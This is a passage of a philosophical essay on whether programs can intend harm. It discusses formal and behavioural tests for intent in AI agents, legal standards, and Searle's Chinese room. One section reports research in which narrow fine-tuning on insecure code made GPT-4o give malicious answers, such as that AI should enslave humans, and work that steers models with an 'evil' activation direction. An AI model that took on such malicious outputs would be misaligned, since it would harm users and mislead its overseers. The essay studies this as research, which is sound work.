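Ward and colleagues found that this addition gives the wrong answer when chance affects the outcome. In their example, a program whose goal is to keep people watching videos shows a user addictive ones, and he watches them. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running, which serves the goal even better, although the program can't make this happen. Falling asleep gives the best possible result, so under the 2018 definition the program intends him to watch if he falls asleep but not if he stays awake, even though what it shows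 him has no effect on whether he falls asleep.

Their repair drops the idea of a best result. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that *another* action would also cause this outcome would make the other action just as good for the agent. For cases with several reasons, they keep the rule about sets. If `a` is what the agent does and `b` is an alternative, the agent intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set `Y` such that:

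1. `Value(a) ≤ Value(b, with Y guaranteed)`
2. No smaller set taken from `Y` satisfies line 1.

They calculate these values in a *causal influence model*, a graph of the agent's decision, the outcomes and their utility (what they are worth to the agent). Each outcome has a rule that determines it from other things in the graph. They guarantee an outcome by replacing its rule with the result that `a` would have produced, then recalculating everything that depends on it.

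### The arsonist and his neighbour's car

In one example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. They give no numbers. The calculation below is not theirs, but it applies their formal definition to a version of the example with no randomness.

Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, setting the fire costs him 10, and the car means nothing to him. Setting the fire is then worth 100 − 10 = 90. If he could get the payout without setting the fire, he would have 100, which is at least as good, so he intends the payout. If the car were certain to be destroyed even without his fire, but he got no payout unless he set it, not setting it would leave him with 0. He would still prefer to set the fire, so he doesn't intend the car's destruction.

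The other rows of the table show what happens if Bob hates Alice and values the destruction of her car at 50.

| Worth of the car's destruction | Cost of the fire | Fire | No fire, payout guaranteed | No fire, car's destruction guaranteed | No fire, both guaranteed | Bob intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | The payout |
| 50 | 10 | 140 | 100 | 50 | 150 | Both |
| 50 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 150 | The payout |
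| 50 | 110 | 40 | 100 | 50 | 150 | Both |

In the second row, neither the payout nor the car's destruction is enough by itself to make Bob put the matches away, but the two together are. In the third row, the payout is enough, so the set no longer includes the car, although Bob would enjoy its destruction as much as before. In the fourth row, either one is enough, so each forms a set by itself and Bob intends both.

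The pattern follows from the role that destroying the car plays in his decision. When the fire costs 10, he would set it just to destroy the car. When it costs 110, the payout no longer covers the cost, so he sets the fire only because the car will burn too. At 60, he wouldn't set it just to destroy the car but would do it for the payout alone, so the car's destruction is a bonus that doesn't affect his choice.

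This is a defensible way to use the word "intends", but it is awkward for a test of malice. Bob hates Alice equally in the last three rows. Yet if matches and petrol became steadily more expensive, he would at first intend to destroy her car, stop intending it once the fire cost 50, and intend it again from 100 until the fire stopped being worthwhile at 150. So an investigator who found that he didn't intend the harm couldn't rule out ill will.

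### Harm that would have happened anyway

The definition must also account for chance. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. He intends a submarine to sail into the mines if it receives his signal, but not if the signal gets lost and the submarine happens to pick the fatal direction, because that would have happened without him. So the definition fixes outcomes only in particular *settings*, each of which specifies everything that chance decides, and leaves out any setting that isn't needed to make the alternative just as good.

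It follows that agents never intentionally cause what they believe they can't influence. This gives the right answer for the sleeping viewer, but a more doubtful one for some murderers. In a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. Suppose instead that Jones is certain of Black's plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Jones still intends to kill Smith, but that his degree of blame for the death is zero. Under the later definition, he doesn't intentionally cause the death at all, because he believes Smith will die whatever he does. The same is true of a firing squad member who hates the prisoner but is sure the others will kill him.

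### What the definition makes of the bombers

The test gives the right answer for both pilots. If the terror bomber knew that the residents were going to die anyway and that morale would then collapse, he would not need to bomb them. He therefore intends their deaths, and nobody had to write that intention into his program. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's prover could not derive it from his wish to break morale. The tactical bomber would still need to destroy the factory, so he doesn't intend the deaths. This holds even if the deaths break morale in the same war, provided that he places no value on morale.

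The definition treats means and ends alike, so it doesn't separate the terror bomber from the pilot who hates the residents. The two still differ in the graph, because the deaths affect the terror bomber's utility only through morale, while for the hateful pilot an arrow leads directly from the deaths to utility. One can test for that arrow by holding morale fixed and checking whether the pilot still prefers the residents dead. With this addition, the test identifies malicious intentions as well as harmful ones.

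### What a court would want

Bob, who knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car, might have trouble persuading a lawyer that he didn't intend it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, argues that definitions for machines should follow existing law, because a definition from psychology or ethics is less likely to protect programmers from legal action. Hal Ashton drew mainly on English and American criminal law. Ward and colleagues summarise his requirements as follows, and the legal examples come from Ashton:

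- The agent must have foreseen that its action could cause the result.
- The result need not have been likely. An assassin who tries a very long shot and happens to hit has still intended to kill.
- The agent's own beliefs matter, not those of a reasonable observer.
- The agent need not have succeeded. In the UK, a person can be guilty of attempting to murder someone who is already dead.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. A man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption still intended to corrupt an official.
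- Side effects can be *obliquely* intended. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die, can be guilty of murder.
- An agent intends the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

Ward and his co-authors say that their definition meets all of these except the one about side effects. That one matters because Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim. It would also cover the tactical bomber, whose innocence researchers tried to establish with logics of intention. The law makes some allowance for people who try to prevent a harm. If a father throws his child from a burning house to save her life, knowing that the fall will injure her badly, Ashton's sources don't want to say that he obliquely intended her injuries.

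Their claim about commitment is less convincing. They evaluate a whole *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and reason that choosing a policy commits the agent to its future actions. But an agent can follow a fixed policy without planning, and planning is central to commitment in Bratman's sense.

Ashton points out that courts would have an advantage with machines, because investigators can sometimes examine their inner workings. A trial judge in an English murder case told the jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head to see what he intended. An investigator with access to an algorithm can sometimes check, for example, the probability it calculated for a death. But many learned programs never predict the results of their actions, so they have no such estimate to check.

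### Testing agents from the outside

For such programs, Ward and colleagues give a second, *behavioural* definition that doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs or utilities. The tester guarantees an outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent acts differently. If so, the agent intended that outcome, subject again to the rule against unnecessary items. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent would choose optimally under every such change to the environment and prefers its actual policy to the alternative only when that policy is strictly better.

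They applied the definition to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the right-hand end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved, so by this test it did intend to get it. Someone who saw the agents only in ordinary levels could easily have thought both wanted the coin. Testing every combination of outcomes would take too long, so strictly the first result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself.

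They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI:

| Situation | What they changed | What GPT-4 did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 tells him to call for help | An ambulance is already on its way | Recommended aspirin | It intended him to get help |
| GPT-4 has instructions to make a user say "banana" and hints at a yellow fruit | The user has already said "banana" | Stopped hinting | It intended him to say it |
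| The same | The user says "apple" instead | Went on hinting | It did not intend "apple" |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive, and GPT-4 provides it | The user adds that he already knows how to make it | Refused | It intended him to know how |

The last verdict looks wrong. Ward and his co-authors suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, in which case it was like the nephew who ran over his uncle without recognising him. Or the new wording may have made it prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A third request that named the explosive without claiming any knowledge would have helped, because if GPT-4 refused that as well, we could not infer from its refusal what it had intended.

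These are demonstrations with a handful of prompts, and Ward and his co-authors decided for themselves when an answer had changed in meaning.

### Was the collision an accident?

Investigators often arrive after the harm, when they can no longer choose the situation in which the agent acts. Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed a method for this case that compares what the agent did with the available actions that would have been most and least effective at causing the harm.

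They model the situation as a *Markov decision process*, a list of states and actions with the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For each state, a program calculates three probabilities of reaching the harm: the highest that any policy could achieve (`Pmax`), the lowest (`Pmin`), and that of the agent's own policy (`P`). Two numbers follow:

`scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin`

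`intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)`

Suppose a driver trying to hit a pedestrian would succeed with a probability of 0.9, the most careful driver would still hit him with a probability of 0.1, and the car under investigation would hit him with a probability of 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. If the scope of agency is small, even a high quotient is weak evidence of intent, because no driver could have done much to change the result. The method therefore gives more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

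In their test case, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. They required an average scope of agency of at least 0.5, and a quotient of at least 0.75 for evidence of intent or at most 0.25 for evidence against it. They also excluded comparisons with cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so there was too little evidence. The program then generated similar scenarios in batches of five, with a drier road, for example, or no truck, or a more cautious pedestrian. With 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope of agency 0.50, and the method reported evidence that the car had hit the pedestrian intentionally. They also compared this car with two others:

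| Driver | Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) explains how he and his colleagues made the drivers. They programmed the first to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second to ignore pedestrians, and the third to be careful. The method therefore recovered what they had programmed, including the second driver's recklessness, which appears as a middling quotient. Nobody has yet checked whether the method's verdicts match those of human judges, which Cano Córdoba says a proper validation would require.

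### What the quotient leaves out

The quotient measures how well a policy brings about a harm, regardless of why the agent chose that policy. When the tactical bomber drops his bomb, he makes the residents' deaths as likely as he can, so his quotient is 1, the same as the terror bomber's. Bob also scores 1 for the destruction of Alice's car when he doesn't care whether it is destroyed. Extra scenarios help only if they separate the aim from the harm, for instance by moving the houses a mile away from the factory.

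Cano Córdoba discusses a related problem in which a car's camera misreads 30 as 80 on speed-limit signs, so the car speeds up to 80 km/h in every slow zone. The method finds evidence of intentional speeding, although the car is trying to obey the signs. He accepts this result because other road users face the same danger either way. That may be enough to decide whether the manufacturer should answer for the car, but not whether the car means any harm. The Bristol robot that tries to help with the wrong information would fail the test for the same reason.

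The thesis also offers a measure of commitment. Roughly, an agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high as long as the outcome is within reach but not practically certain. The aggressive robot from Bristol would count as committed, although it has no plan.

### A scripted villain and a planner

Suppose a programmer writes a villain that always gives the boy the gun in scene three, even if the boy has already come to harm. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, the villain didn't intend the harm, regardless of whether its code labels it `Evil`. The quotient can give the opposite answer, because the villain scores 1 in any scene where handing over the gun is the most harmful thing it could do. To discover that the villain isn't looking for ways to hurt anyone, one would have to vary the scene, perhaps by unloading the gun and leaving a knife on the table.

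A planner that represents the harm as good would behave differently. If the boy were already hurt, it would keep the gun because it would have no reason to give it to him. If somebody else were about to give him the same gun, it would keep its own too, so it intends the means as well as the end. With the knife on the table, it would find a new plan. Either method would show that it intends harm, without anyone reading its formulas.

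The Bristol robots fall in between, since neither follows a fixed script or makes plans. If it were certain that red would end up on the wrong button, all five of the aggressive robot's actions would have the same value, about −0.08. The robot acts only when the values differ by more than 0.2, so it would stop pointing, which under the test means that it intended red to lose. The competitive robot would still head for the correct button, so it didn't intend red's loss.

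A programmer could make the scripted villain pass too, by adding a line for every change a tester might try, such as one that keeps the gun in its pocket if the boy is already hurt. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. Under it, even a thermostat intends to warm the room, since it turns the heating off once the room is warm. They think it becomes more appropriate to say a system has intent the better it fits the model of a rational agent, which is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance.

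In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton describes, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind counts when a program makes a trade. A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate after a fault at the exchange emptied the market. Its programmer had set that price nine months earlier so that the program could operate safely without market data. The exchange wanted the trades declared void, which would have required someone on the seller's side to know that a buyer could accept such a price only by mistake. The court reasoned that the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so it asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the code, not what the program intended when it made the trades.

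## The objection that the programs only follow rules written for them

The Singapore court looked past the trading program to the man who had written it, and most people would probably do the same with a computer villain. They would say that E can't be evil because it only follows rules that Bringsjord's team wrote for it. This objection runs together four claims:

- The label "evil" does no work in the program.
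- The designer fixed the program's behaviour in advance.
- Any intention to do harm belongs to the designer.
- Nothing that follows rules can intend anything.

Some of these may be true of a program while others are false. Three programs that each hand the boy a gun illustrate the differences. The scripted villain, or *script*, follows a fixed line. The *planner* derives this act from a stored wish for the boy to be hurt. The third program, the *learner*, has neither a script nor a stored wish. Its designers collected many examples, and a training procedure adjusted the numbers inside the program until its output resembled the examples.

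### Renaming the parts

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott made fun of his own field in a paper called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. One of his targets was the *wishful mnemonic*, a hopeful name for a part of a program. His main example, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, is a researcher who calls the main loop of his program `UNDERSTAND`. McDermott says this researcher "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and misleads himself most of all. He should call the loop `G0034` instead, McDermott says, and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does part of the work of understanding. In a short review that borrows McDermott's title, Ireson-Paine explains that such names describe what a programmer would like the program to do, not what it does.

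Under this test, `Intends(E, Harm(boy))` becomes something like `G1071(G1072, G1073(G1074))`. In the essay *Truly Part of You*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that if you delete the "suggestive English names, they don't grow back". He asks whether a similar formula is about hamburgers, apples or happiness, and there is no way to tell.

A single line will always fail the test, but a whole program might not. Here is the planner with its most suggestive words replaced:

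1. `G1(E, G3(boy))`
2. `G2(E, Gives(E, boy, Gun) → G3(boy))`
3. `G1(x, q) ∧ G2(x, p → q) → G4(x, p)`

From these lines, a prover derives `G4(E, Gives(E, boy, Gun))`, and the program hands over the gun. Someone who watched the program run for a few days could work out a good deal about the tokens:

- Formulas that begin with `G2` come and go with what the camera picks up, so they work like beliefs.
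- Formulas that begin with `G1` stay in the store whatever the camera picks up, and they start searches for something to do. They work like wants.
- A `G4` formula appears at the end of a search, stays while the program works out the remaining steps, and then starts the motors. It works like an intention.
- The program adds `G3(boy)` when the camera shows the boy bleeding, so `G3` has something to do with injury.

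In this program the names can be recovered, at least roughly, because the tokens are connected to the camera, the motors and each other.

The older programs do worse when their terms are renamed. The frame in BRUTUS.1 would consist of two people, a goal for each of them, a sentence, a place and an act, which could also describe a birthday party. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's longer definition of betrayal holds up better because its content doesn't depend on the names. E's argument about the gun contains no formula about harm to rename. The aggressive robot from Bristol does no better, since its code doesn't show that the wrong button was bad for the other robot.

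Yudkowsky also suggests a stricter test, which is to delete a piece of knowledge and see whether the program could produce it again. If line 2 were deleted, a planner that could learn from watching people get shot would recover it, but for other planners a programmer would have to type it back in. Line 1 is harder to recover because nothing in the planner gives rise to the wish. DAYDREAMER does better because its rules would create the goal of revenge again after the next refusal.

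The trivial version of the claim about the label is that renaming `Harm` to `Q7` changes nothing the machine does. This is equally true of renaming `Gun`, so it doesn't count against malice in particular. The serious version is that nothing in the program fits the label, which has to be checked program by program.

Mitchell objects to a remark by Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the "goal" of its Go program AlphaGo was to beat the best human players. The word "goal" arguably passes McDermott's test, since AlphaGo would still choose winning moves if the goal were called something else. But its choice of moves doesn't depend on whether the opponent is human, so the part about human players fails the test.

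The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats McDermott's warning for today's systems. It allows such terms as shorthand if the writer makes their scope clear and doesn't confuse a comparison of functions with a claim about underlying capacities. By that standard, a writer can call the `G4` formula an intention, meaning that it functions as one. This leaves open whether the formula is about the boy in the way that a person's intention would be.

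### Orders and surprises

In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, Ada Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions to *originate* anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform (quoted in Riedl, 2014, *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*). Alan Turing included her remark among the nine objections to thinking machines that he answered in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. He took it to mean that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

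Turing's reply applies particularly well to theorem provers, because people build them to find consequences that nobody has noticed. The planner's designer wrote three lines and may not know which act it will produce, especially if the store also contains thousands of facts about the boy, the house and the neighbours. She specified only the wish, whereas in the script she also specified the act.

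Surprise is cheap, though. A program with a bug surprises its programmer, and so does a correct program if she was tired when she wrote it. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complain that Turing's own test encourages people to build programs that trick the judges. They propose the Lovelace Test instead. A program passes if:

1. it produces some output;
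2. it can repeat the process that led to the output, so the output isn't a fluke caused by faulty hardware;
3. its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the program produced it.

BRUTUS fails because Bringsjord could trace its most striking line to a pattern that Ferrucci had written. The planner also fails, because its designer can print the derivation and read why the boy receives a gun, however much that result surprises her.

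According to Riedl, critics consider the test unbeatable because anyone with the resources to build a program could also explain its output, given enough time. Even a program that learns would fail, since one could work out what data it needed to produce the output. This uses the word "explain" loosely, because an account of the training data may show where a program's behaviour came from without showing how the program arrived at a particular answer. But if such explanations are enough, the test can't distinguish a lookup script from anything more sophisticated.

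The Lovelace Test also seems to be the wrong test for malice, whatever its merits as a test of creativity. If a detective reconstructs a poisoning in every detail, including why the poisoner hated her husband, he hasn't shown that she didn't mean it. If anything, a good explanation of a crime is how we find out that someone meant it. Predictability doesn't rule out intent either. A man may take credit for his colleagues' work on purpose even though everyone in the office knows he will.

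Fixing a program's behaviour in advance therefore does not rule out an intention. The script does not show an intention to harm because it would hand over the gun whether or not this would hurt anybody.

Riedl proposes a different test that measures range. A judge asks for something such as a story and keeps adding requirements, for example that aliens abduct a boy and that a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat, until the program fails. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The program's score depends on how far it gets on average. In 2014 Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass, mostly because people had to describe each story's world to the program beforehand. BRUTUS would certainly have failed if a judge had asked for a betrayal among beekeepers. Language models now handle such requests easily, but the ability to write about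 any betrayal doesn't show that a program wants to betray anyone.

### The designer's intention

The philosopher Deborah Johnson gives the fullest account of how a program's behaviour depends on the people behind it. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argues that artefacts have intentionality because their designers and users put it there. By intentionality she means something close to function. An artefact is "poised to behave in certain ways" when it receives certain inputs because somebody wanted it to be.

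Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child who steps on it many years after a war. An engineer designed the mine to explode under pressure, and soldiers buried it in that field for their own reasons, though it may seem to act by itself because those people are long gone. She concludes that designer, user and artefact all contribute to the killing, so the mine, unlike a falling rock, isn't morally neutral.

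Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one it finds. It learns which method of breaking in is most efficient for each kind of machine, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks this changes nothing, because "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." In her view, a designer and user who don't know what their program will do are simply taking a risk with other people's computers.

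This is a sensible account of responsibility, but someone can be responsible for harm without intending it. Parents may have to pay for a window that their son broke out of spite, though that doesn't make the spite theirs. Johnson's own example contains no intention to kill that particular child. As she says, neither the soldiers nor the designer had one, even though their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

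The designers of artificial villains mostly don't share their characters' malice. Colby wasn't afraid of the Mafia, and Bringsjord presumably didn't want any boy to be hurt. If E's malice had to belong to its designers, there would be no malice, which is probably the right conclusion about E.

The objection is less obviously right about a planner with a robot arm. Suppose a researcher builds one for a demonstration and forgets to switch it off overnight. It finds a knife in the laboratory kitchen and hurts the cleaner's son. The researcher was reckless, but she never wanted him hurt. The program, however, contains a stored formula that plays the role of a wish to hurt him. We can't deny that the program intended the harm by saying that the intention was really the researcher's, because she didn't intend it.

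Thomas Powers, a philosopher who had written with Johnson on the subject, came to disagree with her. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), he distinguishes external intentional states, such as a map or a sentence on a screen, from internal ones, which can be an agent's own reasons for acting. He imagines a computer with three representations, roughly "Jones stands at these coordinates", "Jones is to be killed" and "use lethal force against Jones". If these states cause Jones's death through the normal working of the software, rather than through a bug or a power surge, Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent.

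One could object that taking a computer apart reveals only circuits and code. Powers replies that one can't find reasons in a brain either. If a scanner showed which parts of a man's brain were active when he behaved strangely, a neuroscientist might learn something from the image, but wouldn't find the man's reasons in it. Beliefs and plans belong to a different level of explanation, for people and perhaps for computers.

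This shows that inspecting a computer's internal workings can't prove that it lacks real intent, but it doesn't show that the computer has any. Powers asks what evidence we could have that a computer's internal states are *not* meaningful to it, and can think of none. One could say the same about a landmine, so the lack of such evidence doesn't show that a computer's states are meaningful to it. Powers also admits that his account is partly speculative and concerns future computers.

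I think there is a better reply to Johnson, one that makes no claims about inner meaning. In a blood feud, a father may raise his son to hate a neighbouring family. The hatred came from the father, who may be to blame for what follows, but it is also the son's. If the father repents on his deathbed, the son may still go looking for the neighbours. Persistence alone isn't enough to make the hatred his own, since a landmine also outlasts the war it was made for. But the son, unlike a mine, will take another road if the neighbours block the first one, and will think of something else if his gun jams. A planner can also change its method when the first one fails.

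An intention's origin therefore doesn't determine who holds it now, and two parties can hold the same one. The script has no intention of its own, because its designer made all the choices. The planner's goal came from its designer, but the planner worked out the plan itself.

Tracing everything back to people is also difficult in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Andreas Matthias's argument that a "responsibility gap" is growing, because the less people can control what a complex system does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Johnson would answer that they are responsible for releasing something they couldn't control. That seems right in many cases, though it makes them reckless rather than malicious.

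### Rules, causes and obedience

The broadest claim is that nothing that follows rules can intend anything, however clever it is. Johnson defends a version of it. On the traditional account that she uses, an action has to meet five conditions:

1. The agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something.
3. The internal states cause what the agent does.
4. This has an effect on the world.
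5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson accepts that computers plausibly meet all of these except the first. She argues that they have no mental states, and that even if they did, they couldn't intend to act, because intending comes from freedom and machines behave from necessity.

To explain what freedom adds, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both think Mary is about to do something terrible, want her to stop, and have a gun within reach. John forms an intention and shoots her, but Jack doesn't. Johnson says the difference comes from their freedom. She doesn't think a computer could get the same freedom from a random element in its program, since we have no way of knowing whether its unpredictability is like ours in the way that matters morally.

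But if John and Jack are alike in every way until the moment of decision, nothing about John explains why he fired and Jack didn't. His firing looks like bad luck, and luck seems a poor basis for intention. Johnson admits that this part of human agency is "somewhat mysterious". *Compatibilists*, philosophers who think freedom and causation can coexist, would look for a difference in the men's characters or in how they weighed their reasons. Intending also may not require freedom. An addict who steals a purse to buy drugs intends to steal it, even if he couldn't have stopped himself.

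Powers argues that human beings are a counterexample to this kind of objection. He assumes that whatever allowed people to become moral agents is subject to the laws of physics, and writes, "There is no ghost; we are all machine." If he is right and people do intend things, then a system whose every step has a cause can too.

A defender of the claim might reply that the laws of physics aren't rules in the relevant sense, because a planet conforms to Kepler's laws without obeying them. To obey a rule, one has to represent it somehow, act because of it and be able to recognise a breach as a mistake. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it is obeying a rule. If her engine dies just as she reaches the light, the car merely conforms to the rule.

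Logic-based agents use some rules that are stored as formulas and others that are just part of how they work. The planner's line 3 is a stored formula, and the prover uses it to choose an act, which is at least similar to obeying a rule. Robert, the robot that destroys its prisoner, even stores a belief afterwards that it should have done something else. But the prover applies modus ponens without consulting a stored rule, because that is how it works. The script is simpler still, because the program reads its line about scene three but has no way to recognise a mistake.

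An agent that obeys rules cannot consult a rule for every step, and must at some point simply conform to one. Lewis Carroll showed why in a short dialogue of 1895. Achilles has the premises P and "if P then Q", and wants a tortoise to accept Q. The tortoise accepts the premises but asks for a further one, that if both are true, Q is true. Achilles writes it down, and the tortoise asks for another, that if all three are true, Q is true, and so on without end. A theorem prover that needed a stored formula before it could apply any other formula would never derive anything, and neither would a person with the same requirement.

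Both meanings of "following rules" create a problem for this objection. If it means conforming to regularities, the objection rules out intent in people as well as programs. If it means obeying, the objection already grants that the program does something very like acting for a reason, which is a strange basis for denying that it can intend. The usual reply is that a program only ever conforms, because obeying a rule requires understanding it, and a program understands nothing. That may be true, and the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room is a famous argument for it, but the objection is now about meaning and no longer depends on someone having written the program's rules.

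### Malice that nobody wrote

Until recently the learner was the least plausible of the three villains, because it was hard to see how a program could pick up malice that its designers had neither written nor rewarded. Jan Betley and colleagues found a case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, and on a selected set of eight, it gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, so the insecure code alone didn't cause it.

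Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, studied the *activations* of two smaller language models, which are the long lists of numbers a model computes while processing text. They instructed each model to be evil, then instructed it not to be, and subtracted the average activations for the second set of answers from those for the first. They named the resulting direction "evil". Adding it while a model writes makes the answers more malicious. They found similar directions for flattery and for making things up. After further training, a model's shift along one of these directions correlated with how strongly it showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

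Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examine in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* why some questions bring out the effect far more than others. A model's activations on a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for runs that learned the narrow task equally well but did less damage elsewhere, and found no strong examples. The training changed the activations for the training prompts and for the unrelated questions in overlapping ways.

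| Claim | Script | Planner | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "evil" does no work | True | False if the renamed formulas still lead to harm | Nobody wrote a label; the direction that researchers later named "evil" does affect the answers |
| The designer fixed the behaviour in advance | True | True of the wish, false of the act | False of the malice and of the particular answers |
| The intention belongs to the designer | True of the only intention there is, usually to portray a villain | Partly; the designer supplied the wish | False, if there is an intention at all |
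| Nothing that follows rules can intend | Makes no difference, since the script has no intention anyway | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The findings count most strongly against the claim that the designer fixed the behaviour in advance. Betley's team couldn't have deliberately used insecure code to make a model malicious before they noticed that training on it had this effect. The model's output still depends entirely on its weights, its input and some random choices, so the findings don't refute the weaker claim that the behaviour has causes.

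The "evil" direction passes McDermott's test unusually well. It is a list of numbers that would have the same effect on the answers if the researchers had called it `G0034`. The label did help them find it, though, because they put the word "evil" in their instructions and used another language model to rate how evil the answers were. The direction may therefore correspond to what people call evil in stories, which isn't always the same as wanting harm for its own sake.

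Johnson could still say that the model learned as people had programmed it to learn, and that they are answerable for the result. But its designers didn't intend the malice in its answers. That malice probably came from the human writing in the model's original training, which is full of villains, and the results from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with much of it being there before the narrow training began. A model that gives a villain's answers could be imitating one, as an actor playing Iago does, although nobody told it to.

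None of this is relevant to whether a rule-following system can have intentions. Language models follow fixed rules of arithmetic, so if following rules prevents the planner from having intentions, it prevents language models from having them too. Giving a malicious answer also takes much less than having a malicious intention. A model that says AI should enslave humans in one conversation and gives a harmless recipe in the next hasn't committed itself to anything, and it had nothing to plan when answering the eight questions.

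## Whether the symbols mean anything to the machine

An observer can work out that the planner's formula `G3(boy)` has something to do with injury, just as a stranger can work out what the note on the fridge is about, but this doesn't show that the formula means anything to the planner. To call the planner's intention real in the full sense, we need a reason to think that its formulas are about a boy, a gun or a wound even when nobody interprets them. Philosophers disagree about what would count as such a reason.

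Two hypothetical agents make their theories easier to compare. Both store the planner's wish for the boy to be hurt, its belief about the gun and its rule for choosing an act. The *character* is a version of E that includes the formulas about harm that were missing from E's interview. People type questions and it prints answers. The *robot* runs the planner and has a camera, an arm and a gun within reach.

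### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. His example is a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. Supporters of what Searle calls *strong AI* held that such a program literally understands the story. Searle had no objection to *weak AI*, which only uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

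Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back answer the questions. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer following the same rules would do, without understanding any Chinese.

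SIUE's *Searle*, a set of course notes, gives a later version of the argument in numbered steps. In slightly different words:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they work on symbols by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents, such as the thought that a boy is hurt.
3. Working on symbols by shape alone isn't enough to give them content.
4. Therefore, running a program isn't enough for having a mind.

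The room is meant to support line 3. The notes treat this line as a truth of logic, because a formal system always has infinitely many interpretations. For example, one can read the character's formulas as a wish for the boy to be hurt and a belief that a gun would do it, or as a wish for the boy to be fed and a belief that a sandwich would do it. Every derivation works on both readings. The character prints the English word "gun", but the link between that word and its token is just another rule for matching shapes.

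Searle denies only that the right program could be enough by itself to make a machine think. He regards the brain as a machine that thinks, and he allows that people might one day build an artificial thinker out of other materials. In his view, intentionality depends on the brain's causal powers much as lactation depends on the body's chemistry, so simulating the brain on a computer wouldn't produce intentionality, just as simulating lactation wouldn't produce milk. However, he doesn't identify which causal powers matter, so it is hard to check whether a given machine has them.

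Searle also points out that a simulated fire doesn't burn anything down. But if a theorem prover imitates a logician step by step, its proof is as valid as hers. Searle's argument works only if intentions are more like fires than proofs, and the comparison with fire doesn't show that they are.

### The thirsty lawn

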